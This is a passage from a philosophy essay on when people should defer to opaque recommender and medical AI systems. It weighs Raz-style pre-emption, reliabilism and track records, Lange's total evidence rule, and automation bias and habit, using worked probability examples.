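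In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a double standard, specifying two kinds of situations that call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. One reason to agree with them is that people already know a good deal about how other people go wrong. A customer can guess that a bookseller may push a friend's novel or be tired of vampires. She has no comparable sense of when a learned model will go wrong, or of which odd purchase in her history is skewing its recommendations. She therefore has to learn this some other way, such as from an account of how the model works or perhaps from evidence about its errors.

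Heinrichs and Knell's account explains how the bookseller can be useful even if she is wrong about her own motives. Suppose she says that a novel is as funny as the last one the customer bought, when in fact she thought of it because she saw its bright cover by the till. The customer can still read a page to see whether it is funny. If it isn't, the customer can complain, and the bookseller has to defend her claim or withdraw it. This requires a claim about the book that the customer can check and a person who will answer for it, but not accurate introspection. An opaque recommender that shows only a title and a cover provides neither the claim nor the person, though a company could supply both without making the model easier to interpret.

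## The view that a good track record is reason enough to defer

Most people take a pharmacist's word about which medicines they can safely combine without asking her to explain the chemistry. Several philosophers think it is reasonable to defer to a recommender in the same way if it has been right often enough. If they are correct, the viewer who says that the service usually suits her has given a good reason for watching film B, and she doesn't need the rationale that Bartmann wants her to have.

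### Authority as a service

The view takes its theory of authority from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz argued that authorities provide a service to the people they direct. According to his normal justification thesis, one person normally has authority over another if the other would comply better with the reasons that already apply to her by following his directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly.

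The saver in the fund case already has reasons to want low fees, a spread of investments and a level of risk that suits his age. If he would satisfy these reasons better by buying the app's picks than by comparing funds himself, the app passes Raz's test for him on which funds to buy. It might fail the test for an accountant who enjoys reading prospectuses, or for the same saver on how much to save.

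Raz also thought that following an authority involves pre-emption, which means that the authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons on the question and is not merely added to them. Suppose two people take a dispute to an arbitrator. They may still think his decision is wrong, but they should act on it and not return to the arguments they made to him. If he has done his job, his decision already reflects those arguments, so anyone who weighed both would count the same considerations twice.

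Raz thought that on some questions it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. A service that could choose people's spouses with fewer mistakes than they make would still not gain authority over whom they marry. Choosing a film for the evening may or may not be such a question, depending on how much the viewer likes choosing.

Linda Zagzebski extended the theory from action to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). On her account, a person is justified in treating someone as an authority if she conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself. The authority's belief then replaces her own reasons for and against holding it. Deferring rests on the person's own judgement about whom to believe, so Zagzebski can say that someone who defers still governs herself.

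The saver must not set aside everything he knows, however. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) identifies a tension between using evidence to find an authority and then believing what it says on its authority. A pre-emptionist can ease the tension by separating the question of which fund is best from the question of whether the app is good at picking funds. The saver sets aside his own reasons on the first question but keeps them on the second, since without them he would have no grounds for deferring.

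The main support for pre-emption is the track-record argument, which Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, traces to Raz and Zagzebski. Suppose a person knows that a source is right more often than she is on some kind of question. If she weighs her own view against the source's, she will sometimes side with herself, and she will usually be wrong when she does, because the source is the better judge. So she does best to stop weighing and follow the source every time.

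### Reliability without understanding

According to this argument, the person needs only good evidence that the source is usually right. She doesn't need to understand how it reaches its conclusions, and some philosophers think she can have such evidence even about a system whose workings nobody can interpret.

Defenders of this view draw on reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't describe that process. People had justified beliefs about what they saw, for example, long before anyone understood optics. Juan Manuel Durán and Nico Formanek developed a version for computer simulations, called computational reliabilism. Durán and Jongsma extended it to medical AI in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021). By their definition, a reliable system's next results are more likely to be trustworthy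 than those of an unreliable system that has been lucky so far.

That sets a low bar, since a system that is right 60 per cent of the time does better than a coin toss. The case for deferring therefore depends mostly on evidence that a given system is reliable enough for its job. Durán and Jongsma imagine a system, dose-AI, that calculates doses of chemotherapy, and they adopt four kinds of evidence from Durán and Formanek. Engineers can compare its answers with known solutions and experimental data. They can test whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is an artefact, for instance of a poor idealisation. They can look at the history of successful and failed implementations. Finally, experts can judge the system and its output. Of these four, only the history of successes and failures is a track record in the everyday sense, and it is the only one that an ordinary viewer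 or saver could collect.

Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on transparency instead. Engineers often try to make a black-box system transparent by building a second algorithm that displays what the first one is doing, as a heat map or a decision tree. But a doctor who looks at the heat map needs a reason to believe that it is accurate, and the second algorithm may itself be opaque, in which case the demand for transparency applies to it too. This is a good reason not to take a heat map at face value, but a poor argument against transparency in general, because engineers could test the second algorithm for reliability as they test the first. Durán and Jongsma also add transparency to their list of evidence and in one sentence call it necessary, which fits badly with their claim elsewhere that more transparency is not always needed. In *Response to our reviewers*, they report that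 several commentators had doubts about reliabilism as an alternative to transparency.

Medicine offers the best precedent for the view. Doctors gave patients aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain, and they were right to, because they had plenty of evidence that it worked. The bioethicist Alex John London has argued that such opacity is common in medicine and that rigorous testing is frequently more reliable than the theories meant to explain the results. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the debate, presents this argument alongside a rebuttal. Researchers often claim that the size of a drug's effect in a trial carries over to ordinary practice, but a learned model's performance can drop badly at another hospital in the same city if the patients or the data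 differ. A company may also update its model without telling the doctor, whereas aspirin remains the same substance. The precedent therefore supports deferring to a system tested recently at the hospital using it, but gives less support to deferring because an earlier version did well in a trial elsewhere.

Philosophers also disagree about whether "trust" is the right word for this attitude. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, defends Baron's claim that people can appropriately trust an unexplainable system if they have a sound inductive basis, meaning enough past cases to support a prediction about the next one. Robertson is arguing against Fan, who holds that opaque systems cannot be objects of trust. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, defends a related claim about science against Koskinen, who wants someone to be able to explain the criteria behind each classification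 on request. Peters replies that human cognition is opaque too, yet scientists can have rational grounds for trusting a colleague's classifications. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, sides with those who require explanations.

Durán and Jongsma conclude that an algorithm's reliability justifies believing its result but does not by itself justify acting on it. They give the example of an algorithm that predicts whether a premature baby will develop sepsis, a life-threatening infection. When it shows a raised risk, some doctors give antibiotics at once. Others wait for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups can accept the prediction and say that they are putting safety first.

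Critics also fear that a system which ranks therapies by how much they lengthen life will override the autonomy of patients who care more about avoiding suffering. Durán and Jongsma answer that the harm comes from the lack of choice, not from opacity. A doctor can show the patient several suitable therapies with their risks and discuss which one fits her values, even if neither of them knows how the system ranked the therapies. That seems right for this worry, since a perfectly transparent system that offered only one therapy would do the same harm.

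### Does a machine qualify as an authority?

Raz and Zagzebski wrote about people, and some definitions of authority exclude machines. Lange distinguishes theories such as Alvin Goldman's, which require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate its reasons, from functional theories, which require it to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. Lange cites Rico Hauswald for a functional theory and, drawing on his *Artificial Epistemic Authorities* (2025), finds good reasons to think that some AI systems may qualify as authorities. They give information and advice, they are more accurate than people in some narrow fields, and the gap between system and user resembles the gap between expert and layperson. An expert's reasoning, like an AI system's, is often opaque to a layperson.

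Others resist this view. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that a language model cannot be an epistemic authority if nobody can hold it accountable. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) denies that high predictive accuracy amounts to genuine expertise or obliges people to rely on the system. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis on the social epistemology of AI, criticises Hauswald among others for revising concepts made for people so that they fit machines, and argues that this does little to settle the important questions.

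We can decide whether to defer to a recommender without first settling what to call it. A thermometer has no beliefs and can't be held accountable, but a parent with a good one does not average its reading with the feel of the child's forehead. If the track-record argument works at all, it works for anything that is reliably more accurate than the person using it. Accountability matters for other questions, such as who is liable when the system is wrong and whether anyone has an incentive to keep it accurate.

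### What deferring does to accuracy

A numerical example can illustrate the track-record argument. A system and a doctor each judge which of two therapies will suit a patient better, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand. The system is right 90 per cent of the time and the doctor 70 per cent. Their errors are independent, so the doctor is no more likely to be wrong when the system is. In 1,000 such cases, both are right in 630, only the system in 270, only the doctor in 70, and neither in 30.

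The doctor and the system disagree in 340 of the 1,000 cases, and the system is right in 270 of those, or 79 per cent. They agree in the other 660, and their shared answer is right in 630 of those, or 95 per cent. A doctor who always follows the system is therefore right 90 per cent of the time. If she tossed a coin whenever they disagreed, she would be right 80 per cent of the time, and if she took her own side in a random fifth of the disagreements, 86 per cent. The track-record argument holds for her, because overriding the system at random lowers her accuracy.

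In the same example, however, pre-emption discards useful information. If the doctor puts her own view aside, she will be 90 per cent confident in every case. She should be 95 per cent confident when the system gives the answer she would have given, and 79 per cent when it doesn't. She picks the system's therapy either way, but she might order another test at 79 per cent and not at 95. Of the system's 100 errors, 70 fall among the 340 disagreements, so a hospital that sought a second opinion only when doctor and system disagreed would review about a third of its cases and have a chance of catching most of the errors.

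The doctor can also beat the system if she knows where she is the better judge. Suppose she is 95 per cent reliable on a tenth of cases that she can recognise, perhaps patients with a rare disease she has treated for twenty years, while the system is still right 90 per cent of the time on them. If she overrides it there and follows it everywhere else, her accuracy is:

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 95% = 90.5%

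Now suppose that she merely feels this sure. She feels it on 30 per cent of cases and is right on 70 per cent of them. If she overrides the system whenever she has the feeling, her accuracy is:

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 70% = 84%

Real expertise raises her accuracy by half a percentage point, and misplaced confidence lowers it by six. The change is always the share of cases on which she overrides the system multiplied by the difference between her accuracy and the system's on those cases. Against a system that is right 90 per cent of the time, that difference can never be more than ten points in her favour, but it can be much larger against her. The best argument for pre-emption is therefore that a person who cannot tell her good hunches from her bad ones should ignore all of them. Experiments are needed to establish whether people can tell them apart.

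The half-percentage-point difference still matters when the cases are serious. Over 100,000 treatment decisions, 500 more patients would get the better therapy. Nobody would bother with so small a difference in the film case, where it is also less clear what counts as a correct recommendation. That depends on what the system's track record measures.

### Where opacity enters the sum

These calculations leave out opacity because they assume that errors are independent. The parties before Raz's arbitrator know he has considered their arguments, so they would be counting those arguments twice if they raised them again. But a doctor using an opaque system doesn't know whether its recommendation already takes into account everything she knows about the patient or none of it.

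The difference affects how much a disagreement should worry her. At one extreme, her errors and the system's are independent, as above. At the other, the system has already used her evidence so well that her opinion adds nothing once she knows its answer. Both cases are compatible with the same track records, 90 per cent for the system and 70 per cent for her.

| Out of 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Her opinion adds nothing |
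|---|---|---|
| Both right | 630 | 675 |
| Only the system right | 270 | 225 |
| Only the doctor right | 70 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 75 |
| System right when they disagree | 79% | 90% |
| System right when they agree | 95% | 90% |

If the doctor's opinion adds no information to the system's recommendation, her agreement or disagreement should not change her confidence in it. If she lowers that confidence to 79 per cent when she disagrees, she counts the same evidence twice. But if her errors are independent of the system's and she stays at 90 per cent, she ignores the evidence her own opinion provides.

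So far the doctor should follow the system in every case, whichever column describes her. That can change when she has strong evidence about a particular patient. Suppose the system recommends therapy A over therapy B, and its record makes the odds 9 to 1 that A is better. The patient has told the doctor about a bad reaction to a related drug, and she judges that the reaction alone favours B by 12 to 1. If the reaction was not in the system's data and the system's evidence was independent of it, she should multiply the odds, which gives 12 to 9 in favour of B. If the reaction was in the file and the system weighted it properly but still recommended A, the odds remain 9 to 1 for A.

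She has the same recommendation and the same fact in both situations, but she should choose B in one and A in the other. She cannot tell from the record which situation she is in. If she thinks, after seeing the recommendation, that the two situations are equally likely, A has about a 66 per cent chance of being better. She should still follow the system, but with far less confidence than its record suggests.

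She does not need to understand the whole model to do better than this. She could learn from a list of its inputs whether it had any information about the reaction, though not how much weight it gave that information. A hospital could also learn something without examining the model, by recording how often its doctors disagree with the system and who turns out to be right. In the table, doctor and system agree in 66 per cent of cases if their errors are independent and in 75 per cent if her opinion adds nothing. This supports the reliabilists, because a more detailed track record can answer part of a question that seemed to require examining the model. But the answer applies to the average patient, not necessarily to the one the doctor is treating.

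### Lange's alternative to pre-emption

Lange accepts that some AI systems may be authorities but argues that people should not let them pre-empt their own reasons. Critics had already raised three objections to pre-emption by human authorities, and he thinks opacity strengthens each one.

Lange's first objection concerns the same gap the table shows. No authority knows everything, so a layperson may have a reason that the authority missed. Lange suspects that people who see an AI system's statistical success will assume it has already taken their reasons into account, and will set those reasons aside more readily than they would with a human expert, whose fallibility is easier to notice.

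Lange also worries about people who live among bad authorities. Jennifer Lackey objects that pre-emption can lock someone into a corrupt community, because a member who has learned to trust its leaders must put aside the reasons that could lead her to question them. Lange adds that an AI system may shape what its users see, which applies directly to recommenders, and that it shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might put users on guard. This second point is overstated, since many systems can report a probability with each answer, but it holds when a recommender simply puts a film at the top of a screen.

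Lange's remaining objection is that pre-emption cuts people off from the grounds of their beliefs. Other people share enough of a human expert's framework to partly reconstruct how she reached her view, but a doctor who abandons her own medical reasoning for an opaque system's verdict gets no reasoning in return. This objection depends on what pre-emption requires of her. Raz let the parties to an arbitration keep their opinions of the decision as long as they did not act on them, so a doctor could follow the system and still remember why she would have chosen otherwise. Perhaps few people would keep thinking through questions whose answers they have agreed not to use, but Raz's version does not require them to stop.

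In place of pre-emption Lange proposes a total evidence view, on which the system's output is one weighty reason that the user combines with her own. He turns it into a rule. A user should withhold or revisit her deference if any of these conditions holds:

1. The question lies outside the domain in which someone has validated the system. The trial enrolled only adults, for example, and the patient is twelve.
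2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
4. The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider, such as the bad reaction that the patient mentioned.

Otherwise, she defers. Lange thinks few current systems meet the standard for authority, because they would need sustained accuracy, continuing checks and a way for users to notice when a condition holds. He thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close. The saver's app probably does not, because its results are still decades away. In stating the case for pre-emption, Lange also mentions that AI systems work without economic pressure. That description fits the app poorly, because its owner earns commission on some of the funds.

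### Is the rule really different from pre-emption?

Lange's rule looks a lot like pre-emption with a list of exceptions, though he presents it as an alternative to pre-emption. When none of the conditions holds, the user defers, and her own reasons make no difference to what she does. Suppose the doctor leans slightly towards therapy B because of blood results that she knows the system had. No condition applies, so Lange tells her to choose A, as a pre-emptionist would.

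Pre-emptionists can accept most of the exceptions too. The conditions about validation, bias and rival authorities all concern whether the system is the best guide to the question, and a person who lets the system's advice replace her own reasons about the question still keeps her reasons for trusting or doubting the source. Raz pointed out that an authority could keep its function even if people were free to ignore its clear mistakes. He distinguished clear mistakes from great ones with the example of adding up a long column of numbers. If exactly one of the numbers has a fraction and the total is a whole number, anyone can see at a glance that the total is wrong, even if only by a little. A total that is out by thousands may look fine until someone does the whole sum again. The user can act on clear mistakes without redoing the authority's work.

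On the remaining condition, novel evidence, a pre-emptionist could say that a verdict replaces only the reasons it should already reflect, so a fact the system never had still counts. This amendment follows naturally from Raz's worry about counting reasons twice, and with it the two views give the same advice on all four conditions.

The two views still differ about confidence. On a true total evidence view, the doctor is surer of a therapy that she would have chosen herself. But Lange's rule only covers whether to believe a claim or its opposite, so it doesn't distinguish 79 per cent confidence from 95. A more faithful total evidence view would have the doctor form her own opinion before she sees the system's, so that she could treat their agreement or disagreement as evidence. This would also do more to preserve doctors' skills, one of the benefits Lange claims, than a rule that lets her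 defer until something looks wrong. But it takes time, which nobody would spend on a screen of film recommendations.

The condition about novel evidence also sets no minimum strength for the new reason. A fact that favours B by 7 to 3 should not overturn a pick that favours A by 9 to 1, even if the system lacked that fact, whereas the bad reaction, at 12 to 1, should. Once the condition applies, Lange suggests that the user either give the system the missing information and ask again, or weigh her reasons against its answer. Asking again is better where the system allows it, because it removes the doubt about whether the system had the fact. But to apply the condition at all, she must judge what the system plausibly did not consider, and opacity hides that from her. A cautious doctor could find the condition satisfied for almost every patient and, by the earlier sums, risk ending up at 84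 per cent. A trusting doctor could find it satisfied for almost none and never get beyond 90.

### Right but not knowing

Suppose that the system is reliable, none of Lange's conditions holds and the doctor defers. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025) argue in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity* that the doctor may still not know that the output is true. In their example, a doctor believes an opaque AI system's prediction of a patient's risk of recurring breast cancer. The prediction is correct and the doctor has evidence that the system is reliable, but they say the doctor was lucky to be right.

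The argument relies on the widely held view that a person does not know something if she is right only by luck. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to show the correct time has a true belief but does not know the time. Many philosophers explain such cases with a safety condition, on which a person knows something only if she could not easily have been wrong when forming her belief in the same way. The person looking at the clock could easily have been wrong, since she would have formed a false belief if she had looked a minute later.

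Schmidt and colleagues propose their own version, Safety*, which they apply relative to the doctor's perspective. AI systems sometimes malfunction, the stakes for the patient are high, and the doctor cannot check whether this output is correct. So, from his perspective, his belief could easily be false, even given his evidence that the system is generally reliable. If Safety* is necessary for knowledge, he does not know the patient's risk.

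Doctors already rely on laboratory tests they cannot check, so the argument proves too much if it implies that a doctor does not know her patient's blood count. Schmidt and colleagues could reply by pointing to the opacity of the AI system. People understand how blood analysers fail, so laboratories run control samples and flag implausible results, while a learned model may fail in ways that nobody has thought to test for. For example, it might have learned to predict recurrence partly from the type of scanner a hospital uses, and would then go wrong when the hospital replaced the scanner. This reply makes the threat to knowledge depend on how well someone monitors the system. A reliabilist can accept that, and it fits the earlier point that a record from one place and time may not hold elsewhere.

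The doctor can also defer rationally without knowing that the prediction is true. She often has to treat a patient before anyone knows what will happen, and if following the system gives her a 90 per cent chance of choosing the better therapy when her own judgement would give her 70, she has a good reason to follow it. But if she does not know that the risk of recurrence is low, she cannot honestly tell the patient that it is. She can say that a system which has usually been right about patients at this hospital predicts a low risk, and that neither of them can check whether it is right this time.

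## The view that unthinking habit is the danger, not opacity

A doctor who tells her patient that neither of them can check the system's prediction has at least thought about whether to follow it. By her two-hundredth patient, she may click "accept" before she has finished reading. The system is no more opaque than on the first day and may be just as reliable, but she now follows it out of habit rather than for reasons she has considered.

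Those who blame habit see this change as the real danger. Bartmann would ask engineers to explain the recommendation, and a reliabilist would ask them to test it. Someone who worries about habit would look at the user instead, and would worry just as much about a system with a short, simple rule.

### What makes deference deliberate

The saver who compared four apps and chose one defers to it deliberately. He had reasons for deciding to follow this app on this kind of question, and he still accepts them. He is also ready to stop if he comes across a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens a person's reason to follow a source. Lange's conditions for withholding deference are all defeaters in this sense.

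Any of these marks can be missing. If the app starts to suggest life insurance and the saver buys what it suggests, his old decision doesn't cover the purchase, because he compared the apps only on funds. If he chose the app for its cautious funds and now wants to take more risk, he is still acting on a decision whose reasons he has given up. And if he reads that fund companies can now pay for a higher place in the list and carries on as before, he was never ready to stop following the app.

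He does not need to remember his reasons in detail. Few people could say how four apps compared three years ago, or why they chose their bank. It is enough that he still thinks the app is cheap and sensible and would reconsider if someone gave him grounds to doubt it.

Deliberate deference can also become habitual. The saver made his decision in January and has tapped "buy" every month since without thinking about it. His brother taps "buy" just as automatically every payday, but he never decided to defer to the app. It came with his phone, and he first tapped "buy" because the button was there. The difference would matter if the app doubled its fees, because the saver would be paying more than he had agreed to, while his brother had never asked what a reasonable fee was.

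### Four cases

A habit can start with a decision, so the table below counts deference as deliberate if it is based on a decision with all three marks, even if the person no longer thinks about whether to defer each time. The other column lists habits that formed without a decision.

| | Deliberate | Automatised, with no decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparent** | A reader picks a news app that lists articles newest first, because she wants to miss nothing, and reads from the top. | A viewer lets autoplay run through a channel's videos in the order of posting until one in the morning. |
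| **Opaque** | A viewer tests a film service for a month, enjoys most of its picks, and from then on watches the top one unless the picks get worse. | A shopper buys whatever the supermarket's app has put in his basket. |

The viewer on autoplay understands the rule and could predict the next video, so an explanation would tell her nothing new, and she would still be tired at work. The viewer who tested the film service doesn't know how it ranks films, yet her reliance on it seems sensible. Opacity is therefore neither necessary for the harm nor enough to cause it.

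However, these cases are invented, and other examples fit the same cells less neatly. Suppose the saver had tested his app for a month before adopting it. He would belong in the same cell as the viewer who tested the film service, but a month of returns is almost no evidence of how a fund will perform over the thirty years he will hold it. His mistake would lie in his reasons, not in habit. Plenty of unthinking deference is also harmless. An office worker loses nothing by always taking the lift that the lobby display assigns her.

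Even the shopper may eat well for years if the app is good, but he has no protection if it gets worse. If the supermarket began to favour the products with the highest profit margin, he would have no standard by which to notice the change. Relying on a system out of habit, without having decided to, is therefore more a risk than a harm in itself, and its size depends on how likely the system is to change or to have suited the person badly from the start.

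### Automation bias

Psychologists have studied unthinking reliance in pilots and doctors as "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on automated advice even when other information contradicts it. The philosophical paper *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) finds two accounts of it in this research.

On one account, the bias is a mental shortcut. People save effort by relying on an automated signal instead of looking around for themselves. A pilot who takes this shortcut may follow a wrong instruction from the system, or fail to correct a drift in altitude because no alarm has sounded. On the other account, the bias comes from too much trust. Good experience with a system, or its reputation for objectivity, leads people to trust it more than its performance warrants, and Jovchevski and colleagues list opacity among the things that can contribute.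 Someone taking the shortcut never looks at contrary evidence, while someone with too much trust may look at it and still side with the system.

Jovchevski and colleagues call the failure to look at contrary evidence "weak" automation bias and regard it as negligence. They reserve "strong" automation bias for people who have considered the contrary evidence and still follow the system. They argue that only the strong form is deference to the system's authority, and only that form raises their worry about autonomy. This fits poorly with the habit view, because on their account a doctor who accepts a recommendation before reading the scan is merely negligent, while the threat is to the autonomy of a doctor who studies the scan, sees grounds for concern and follows the system anyway.

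Jovchevski and colleagues' main example is a radiologist whose system labels a lung nodule benign. He sees that the nodule has spiky edges and the patient has smoked for years, both well-known warning signs, and judges the nodule probably not benign. He discharges the patient anyway, because he thinks the system is more likely to be right. They say that his action conflicts with his own belief. Many theories of autonomy require that people not act on beliefs they could easily see to be inconsistent, so by their standard he has not governed himself.

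They concede that the argument fails if he is unsure of his judgement and trusts the system more, which is a large concession. The doctor whose system had the better record was right in only 21 per cent of her disagreements with it when their errors were independent. A radiologist in the same position can think, without contradiction, that the signs point to cancer but that the nodule is probably benign because the system disagrees with him. His mistake is to discharge the patient when there is still a 21 per cent chance that he is right. He should order another scan, which doesn't require him to decide that he knows better than the system.

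A different argument in the paper is more persuasive. Autonomy requires the capacity to revise one's beliefs, so a person's trust should fall if the system keeps making mistakes. One error need not change her mind about a source that is usually right, but if a long run of errors makes no difference, her trust no longer depends on the evidence. She then lacks the readiness to stop that marks deliberate deference. The doctor who clicks before reading lacks it too, because she never finds out about the errors. The argument therefore applies beyond the cases of strong bias for which the paper offers it.

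Excessive trust is harder to identify. Jovchevski and colleagues would look at whether reliance led to correct or incorrect decisions. But a doctor who always follows a system more accurate than she is will sometimes give up a correct answer of her own. Each of those cases looks like too much trust, even though the same policy saves her from her own mistakes far more often. Her trust has to be judged across all her decisions, and by what she knew when she made them.

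Their example of a loan officer shows why the second condition matters. The officer thinks an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is creditworthy, though he is not confident. The system rates her a high risk, and he knows that its training data contain too few people who earn their living from gig work. He follows the rating because the system has generally served him well. Jovchevski and colleagues say we could call the decision biased if it proved incorrect. But he is at fault for ignoring a defeater in this case, even if she later fails to repay the loan.

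They also argue that people can lose the sense that they are entitled to judge for themselves. If a hospital requires a doctor to justify in writing every departure from the system, but not her agreement with it, disagreeing becomes a burden. As she disagrees less, she gets less practice and trusts herself less. On this account, the hospital is partly responsible for the habit. Deferring out of habit differs from deferring out of caution. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risks of their decisions. Better habits of attention would not help these people, because they already know why they defer.

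The paper adds that when lives are at stake, a professional has a duty to justify her decision by the facts of the case, not only by the system's past reliability. She may still follow the system if she has thought critically about it. This duty is a good reason for her to look at the case, since otherwise there is little point in having her there, but not a reason to overrule the system whenever she disagrees.

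### Can a habit be rational?

If people acted rationally only when they deliberated first, very little of what they do would be rational. Peter Railton has raised a deeper problem, which is that this standard leads to a regress. If acting for a reason required a person to first recognise the reason and decide to be guided by it, then that decision, which is also an act, would require another recognised reason and another decision, and so on without end. At some point she must respond to a reason without first deciding to. Railton calls practised conduct of this kind fluent agency. A good driver who sees a ball roll into the road brakes before she has formed a thought, and she brakes because a child may be running after it.

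The driver's braking reflex is trustworthy because years of driving have corrected it. A viewer's habit of taking the top recommended film can improve in a similar way, because she remembers the bad picks that spoiled her evening. The saver gets no such correction for decades, so although he may tap "buy" as smoothly as the driver brakes, this doesn't show that he is skilled.

Habits that carry out a decision have a further defence. A policy is an intention that covers a whole class of occasions, such as the saver's intention to buy the app's pick every month. Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, points out that people with limited time plan so that they don't have to decide everything at the last moment. Plans would be useless if people kept reconsidering them. Whether people reconsider a plan is usually a matter of habit rather than deliberation. Bratman thinks it is reasonable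 not to reconsider if the habit serves the person's rational desires well enough in the long run.

Suppose the saver has £50,000 in the app's funds and learns that a rival charges 0.01 percentage points less. Switching would save him £5 a year. If he compared the two, he would rightly switch, but the saving hardly justifies the time, so he can reasonably stay with the app. If the rival charged 0.4 points less, he would save £200 a year, and a good habit of reconsidering would lead him to compare them.

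Bratman adds the limit that sticking to a plan is "habit worship" when it is obvious to someone that reconsidering would be worth the trouble, unless she has a special reason to distrust her own judgement. A doctor whose system has a better record than hers has such a reason when she thinks its choice of therapy is obviously wrong. But that record gives her no reason to distrust herself when she notices that the patient is twelve and the trial enrolled only adults.

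This defence covers the saver, who made a reasonable decision in the first place, but not his brother. *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes* (Pettit 2000) contains an idea that may help the brother. Pettit tries to explain how self-interest can shape the conduct of people who seldom think about it. He suggests that they run on automatic pilot until an alarm bell makes them consider what they stand to lose. He compares this to a ball rolling in a straight line between rows of posts. The posts don't move the ball, and it may never touch them, but they explain why it would stay on course if something pushed it.

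Pettit does not discuss deference to machines, but his idea applies to it. A person can control a habit that she never thinks about, as long as she would step in if it began to serve her badly. That matters more than whether she ever made a decision. Pettit's examples of alarms that would prompt her to step in include an unfamiliar situation, a bad experience in similar circumstances, and the discovery that her peers are doing better. If the brother would drop the app on hearing that his colleagues pay half as much elsewhere, his interests have some control over his habit.

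Control of this kind has two weaknesses. Pettit quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who held that an action done from habit may still be rational. If the habit ever stopped serving the person's desires according to his beliefs, Lewis wrote, "it would at once be overridden and corrected by conscious reasoning". The first weakness is that this correction depends on what the person believes. If the app is expensive and the brother thinks it is cheap, he sees no reason to change his habit. The second is that he cannot tell from the lack of correction whether the habit serves him well or his beliefs are wrong. He could check, for instance by comparing the app's fees with a rival's once a year.

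People can also keep following a recommender out of habit when they know enough to stop. In their *Introduction* to a journal issue on habit, Bermúdez and Felletti (2021) retell an example from Kalis and Ometto, who ask when habitual responses are done for reasons. Soviet soldiers landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched away from the plane in perfect formation. Bermúdez and Felletti explain such slips by saying that habit tends to repel the attention that skilled action needs. They also stress that habits can be flexible within familiar settings, so acting from habit need not be mindless. But a person who would sincerely say that she'd stop following the app if its owner changed may read at breakfast that it has been sold and still tap "buy" at lunch.

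### Whose habit is it?

A company that profits from a habit may also have produced it. Autoplay starts the next video unless the viewer intervenes, so only stopping takes effort. The resulting habit hardly seems to be her own policy. Bonicalzi and colleagues count the power to reshape users' identities among the threats that recommenders pose to autonomy. If recommenders have that power, even the viewer's later approval of her habit may result partly from the system, particularly if it has changed her tastes.

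The origin of a habit doesn't settle whether it is hers, though. Parents, schools and employers start many of people's habits, and Bonicalzi and colleagues themselves consider it naïve to think of the self as insulated from outside influence. In *Habitual agency*, Owens (2017) describes a man who keeps his swimming trunks on at a beach where most people are naked. He doesn't weigh the merits of doing so, but has always worn trunks because his parents told him to when he was a child. Owens thinks the man can still act freely, because people can judge whether a habit is good and, through that judgement, determine whether they keep acting on it.

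By this test, the shopper's habit could be his own even though he never decided to adopt it. Owens is interested in habits that grow out of repeated choices in which the person saw some point, and he contrasts them with automatic routines, such as probing a gap in one's teeth with one's tongue. A viewing habit formed through autoplay meets the test less well, because the viewer chose the first video but not the one that followed. If the service waits for her to tap, the habit is closer to being her own, even if she taps without much thought.

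The worry is more serious when the company that shapes the habit also controls the warnings that might break it. Suppose the saver's app messages him when his fund beats the market but not when it lags. He may be sincerely ready to stop relying on the app, but he will never hear anything that would make him stop. This could happen even to someone who decided carefully at the start.

### With nothing to check, checking lapses

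Opacity makes both problems worse. A reader whose news app lists articles by date would notice an old one at the top without setting out to check, because she can see both the rule and its result. A viewer looking at an opaque film ranking doesn't know what would put a film at the top, so no film looks out of place there. Looking closely gains her nothing, and she will probably stop. Her deference can then change from deliberate to automatised without her deciding to let it.

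She can still judge the service by how much she enjoys its picks, but this is an imprecise test. Suppose one pick in ten used to disappoint her and, after a change in the model, two in ten do. If each film is an independent draw, she has a 62 per cent chance of at least two disappointments in her next ten films, but she would have had a 26 per cent chance even without the change. Two bad films in ten are therefore weak evidence that the service has got worse, and she would have that evidence only if she kept count. Someone who could see that the service had begun to favour its own productions would know much sooner that it had got worse.

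Jovchevski and colleagues apply the term "automation bias" only where contrary evidence is accessible, meaning that a person with the right expertise could recognise it without unreasonable effort. The less a system and its surroundings give people to check, the less anyone can accuse those people of bias or negligence. They may be blameless but still poorly protected from the system's errors, so blaming habit alone would miss part of the cause.

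To keep people checking, Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding friction, meaning features that make users stop and think. A "reflection machine" asks users questions, such as why the system made this suggestion or what else could explain the symptoms. Another design, taken from Veluwenkamp and Buijsman, builds defeaters into the system. Some warn that the data behind a recommendation may be unreliable. Others present evidence against the recommendation itself, so that a doctor whose system diagnoses condition A also sees the laboratory values that point to condition B. Jovchevski and colleagues prefer this second kind for countering automation bias. It also suits opaque systems, because the laboratory values come from the patient's record and nobody has to interpret the model to find them.

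A question alone helps less when the system is opaque, because a viewer asked why the service chose film B cannot answer. Questions work better when she can answer them from her own knowledge, such as whether she wants something slow tonight. Jovchevski and colleagues recognise that people may come to click through the prompts without thinking, as they did with the recommendations, and that too many warnings would overload them. They suggest unpredictable follow-up questions, which might suit a hospital but would drive most people away from a film service.

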